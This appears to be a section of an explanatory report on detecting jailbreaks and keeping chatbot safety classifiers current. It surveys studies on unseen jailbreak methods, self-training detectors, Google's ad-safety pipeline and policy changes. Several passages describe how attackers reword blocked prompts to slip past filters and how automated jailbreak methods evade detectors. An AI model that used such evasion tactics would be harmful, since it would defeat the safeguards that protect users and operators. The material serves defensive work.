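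*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks whether a series of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety training) came from a known method. The software compares the chatbot's internal representation of each prompt with those of earlier prompts from each known method. A prompt made with one known method usually looks strange next to examples of the others, so it raises an alarm only if the recent prompts don't fit any known method.

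One version averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and requires three high readings in a row. It detected 46% of unseen attack methods. Another version, which adds up evidence over the whole series, detected 65%, but old evidence can still affect it after an attacker changes method.

These series contained only attacks. In ordinary traffic where an attack makes up 0.01% of prompts, only about one in 1,000 runs of ten prompts would include it. Applying the test to each account's prompts separately might work better, since someone who has found a working attack may use it repeatedly.

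#### Reports from users and from the public

Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor learns of new kinds of harmful content mainly from its customers. In one example, a bank notices that its traffic includes requests for help with gambling that the classifier let through.

A bank has good reason to report a problem with its own chatbot, but a person who asks a chatbot for something dangerous and gets it usually has little reason to report it. Reports therefore work best when someone other than the person asking sees the conversation or is harmed by it, as with threats on a social platform.

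Attackers sometimes publish their methods. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes software that collects jailbreaks from research papers, community write-ups and other public sources, and uses them to update its defences. The software detected 94% of harmful prompts in a test with ten types of jailbreak. An operator could use such software to prepare for an attack before anyone tries it on the operator's service, but the software offers little help against attackers who keep their methods private.

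#### Splitting the reviews

These searches compete with random audits for reviewers. Suppose the operator uses 50 of the 200 daily reviews to read one prompt from each of 50 new clusters. The average wait before an attack appears in a random audit rises from 50 to 67 days. The average wait over all attacks still falls if the clusters reveal more than about a quarter of them within a day. The operator can estimate that share by checking how often attacks discovered in other ways had formed clusters beforehand.

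### Google's search and monitoring system

Another method is to start from known harmful cases and search for similar ones. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google does this to find advertisements that are offensive when shown with a particular search. For example, an advertisement for a "night out" dress is harmless by itself but inappropriate when someone is searching for dresses for eight-year-old graduates. The advertising system handles about 100 billion pairs of searches and advertisements a day.

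People labelled a mixture of pairs that users had seen and pairs that existing filters had rejected. The displayed pairs included offensive material that the filters had missed. Without the rejected pairs, the new classifier might not have learned to recognise the material that the filters were already catching. A chatbot operator also needs both kinds of example, because attackers can return to an old wording if a retrained classifier no longer recognises it.

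Offensive pairs were still very rare, so software linked advertisements that had similar images and landing pages. It then spread the label "offensive" along these links from known cases, and used the advertisements with the strongest connections to find borderline pairs. People labelled several thousand of these pairs. A large model trained on human labels then labelled millions more to train a smaller, faster classifier for live use. The search can find an offensive image that returns with different text, but it cannot find an advertisement unlike any known case.

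After launch, software tracked a moving average of the classifier's scores and alerted engineers to large changes. The large model regularly rescored samples of live traffic to check the small one, and the system retrained the classifier periodically on new data.

In prompt review, a moving average of the scores would probably reveal a fivefold rise in familiar kinds of harm, but it would not reveal the attack in the audit example. If the average score is 0.1% and attack prompts scored 0.01% replace 0.01% of the traffic, the average falls only to 0.09999%. Checks by the large model can find mistakes that only the small model makes, but the two may share other mistakes because the small model learned from the large model's labels.

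In a live experiment, the new classifier cut the number of offensive pairs shown to users by more than 80% without increasing the false positive rate. A third model judged the results. Kumar and colleagues gave it a different design from the model that supplied the training labels, to make shared errors less likely. But both were versions of Google's Gemini, so some errors common to the two may have gone uncounted.

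### A jailbreak detector over ten months

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested how quickly a classifier goes out of date and whether it can keep up without more human labels. They used about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreak appearances using records from a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks from a list of 76, favouring those that were popular or quickly gaining votes. Most of the other jailbreaks came from online forums, and the harmless prompts came from real conversations with chatbots.

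One study trained a detector on the first month's human labels and tested it on the later months, at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Without retraining, the detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks overall and 94.5% in the last month. Weekly retraining raised the overall figure to 99.7%, whether people labelled every new prompt or the detector supplied its own labels. The second method, called self-training, needed no new human labels.

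Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to label the next week's prompts correctly. It did worse when it started from only the first week's human labels. With 0.3% of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, the self-trained detector then caught 97.3% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 95.6% when retrained monthly. A detector that was never retrained caught 95.5%, and one retrained on human labels still caught 99.8%.

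Self-training could work less well than these results suggest when harmful prompts are rare. About one prompt in six in this dataset is a jailbreak. At its best error rates, the detector would correctly label nearly 3,900 prompts as harmful and mislabel only about 20 harmless ones. If jailbreaks made up 0.1% of traffic, about half of its "harmful" labels would be wrong, and it would train on them as if they were correct.

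The detector also failed when the change was sudden. Piet and colleagues created prompts with two automated attack methods that did not appear in the dataset. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, the detector caught only 10% from one method and 14% from the other.

A separate monitor caught 51% and 79%. It examines a prompt's effect on a language model rather than its wording. When an answer looks harmful, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tests whether the jailbreak also gets answers to ten other forbidden requests. The monitor needs no labels, but it can act only after a model has produced a harmful answer. It also wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues suggested using it to flag possible new attacks for analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the detector's training data.

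### Why uncertainty sampling can fail

Uncertainty sampling would probably never choose the attack in the audit example, because the classifier scores the attack as safe with high confidence. The method could also use the whole review budget on unusual but harmless prompts. Suppose a new video game leads thousands of players to ask about raids and explosives, and the classifier scores these prompts near 50%. If the algorithm picks a week's 300 prompts in one batch, all of them could be about the game, even though a few dozen labels might be enough to train the classifier to classify such prompts correctly.

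Novelty detection can also flag prompts from the same game, but clustering them limits the reviewer time wasted. A reviewer can read a few prompts from the cluster, label them harmless and move on.

Focusing training on difficult examples can also make a detector worse. To save computing time, Piet and colleagues tried retraining a detector on only the prompts it was least sure about. With 1% of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, the detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks without retraining, 99.8% after retraining on all the data, 97.8% after retraining on the most uncertain half, and 96.8% after retraining on the most uncertain tenth. The detector had labeled these prompts itself, and its labels are least reliable where it is least sure, so the experiment is a warning about self-training more than about human labels.

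Ming and colleagues found a similar effect with examples whose labels their software had checked. On requests for help with gambling, the deployed classifier caught only 43% of harmful prompts, so most of its difficult examples were harmful. When they trained the next version on 2,080 difficult examples alone, it reached an F1 of 0.90 and wrongly flagged nearly 9% of harmless prompts. Adding 660 easy examples, with a higher share from the class it already handled well, raised F1 to 0.99 and cut the false positive rate to 1.5%. A team that chooses labels by uncertainty could get easy examples from its random audits without extra labeling.

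### Retraining within a day

Once staff have confirmed a new threat, Sangfor can update its classifier in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours manually. People spend about two hours of this confirming the problem and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new kind of harmful content, the harmless examples cover the same subject, such as advice on quitting gambling, so the classifier cannot rely on topic alone. Software checks the examples, drops some of the easy ones and retrains the classifier.

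The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without further help. It failed on an attack in a language with little available text, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. Ming and colleagues deliberately kept the step where people confirm each threat, because it makes the training data harder for attackers to corrupt.

Fast retraining helps much less if discovery is slow. If random auditing takes 50 days to find an attack, cutting retraining from three days to one reduces the total time the attack works by only about 4%.

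### Users who adapt to the filter

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers knew nothing about the detector and did not try to evade it. In practice, someone can reword a blocked prompt and try again. If each wording of a harmful request independently has a 10% chance of getting through, someone who tries ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Holding the account for review after three blocked attempts cuts this to 27%.

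Harmless users reword their prompts too. If the system blocks a parent's question about pesticides, the parent might add that a child will be sleeping in the room. The extra detail may help the classifier, but a rule that counts blocked attempts could treat the parent like an attacker. A person should therefore read the series of attempts before the operator bans anyone.

The odds correction can't fix scores after this kind of change, because harmful prompts no longer look the same. Lowering the band's bottom edge helps only until users find wordings that score even lower.

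Random reviews make this harder for attackers, because a prompt with any score may be reviewed. If every prompt that gets through has a 1% chance of review and someone sends 100 harmful prompts, there is about a 60% chance that the illustrative reviewer will recognise at least one. The operator can then search the account's other prompts and look for similar ones from other users.

### When the rules change

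Retraining a classifier on recent prompts does not teach it a new policy if those prompts are labelled under the old policy. Self-training would be especially bad, because the classifier would keep labelling new prompts by the old rule. Piet and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the correct label for a given prompt never changes.

An operator should first check whether the new policy changes what counts as harmful or only how serious the harm is. If the operator decides that letting a betting tip through is 10 times as bad as blocking a harmless prompt, instead of 100 times, the old labels remain valid. The operator only needs to move the threshold to 9.1% and the band to 0.55%–48.7%.

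If the definition changes, some old labels become wrong, and newer ones may take a very long time to outweigh them. Suppose an operator that used to ban betting tips now allows them, but still has 3,000 old labels marking them as harmful. If the classifier's score for betting tips matches the share of betting-tip labels marked harmful, the operator would need 300,000 correct new labels to bring that score below the blocking threshold, or about 19 years of work at 300 a week. Removing the 3,000 old labels from the training data solves the problem immediately.

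The imbalance reverses when a rule becomes stricter. If the 3,000 old labels are "harmless" and the operator now bans betting tips, about 30 new "harmful" labels are enough to push the score over the threshold. But a score of 1% is far too low for something the rules always forbid, and it would put every betting tip in the middle of the review band. The old labels should be discarded in this case too.

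Few operators will need to relabel everything. Relabelling 10,000 old prompts at 300 a week would take 33 weeks, but if only 300 of them concern betting, relabelling those takes one week. Those prompts are easy to find if reviewers recorded the reason for each verdict and the version of the policy they used. Otherwise, the operator has to search the text and may miss some. To check the search, reviewers can relabel a random 300 of the remaining prompts. If none of the correct labels in that sample has changed, the operator can be 95% confident that the new rule affects fewer than about 1% of the rest.

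Reviewers also need time to learn a new rule. If their accuracy temporarily falls to 70% on harmful prompts and 80% on harmless ones, the band narrows to 0.28%–2.6%. Labels from this period may need a second review before anyone trains a model on them.

Sangfor retrains each version from the same starting model on all the examples kept from earlier rounds. This preserves what earlier versions learned and works well as long as rule changes only add prohibitions. If the company lifted a prohibition, it would have to remove or relabel that category's examples before the next round, or every later version would learn the old rule.
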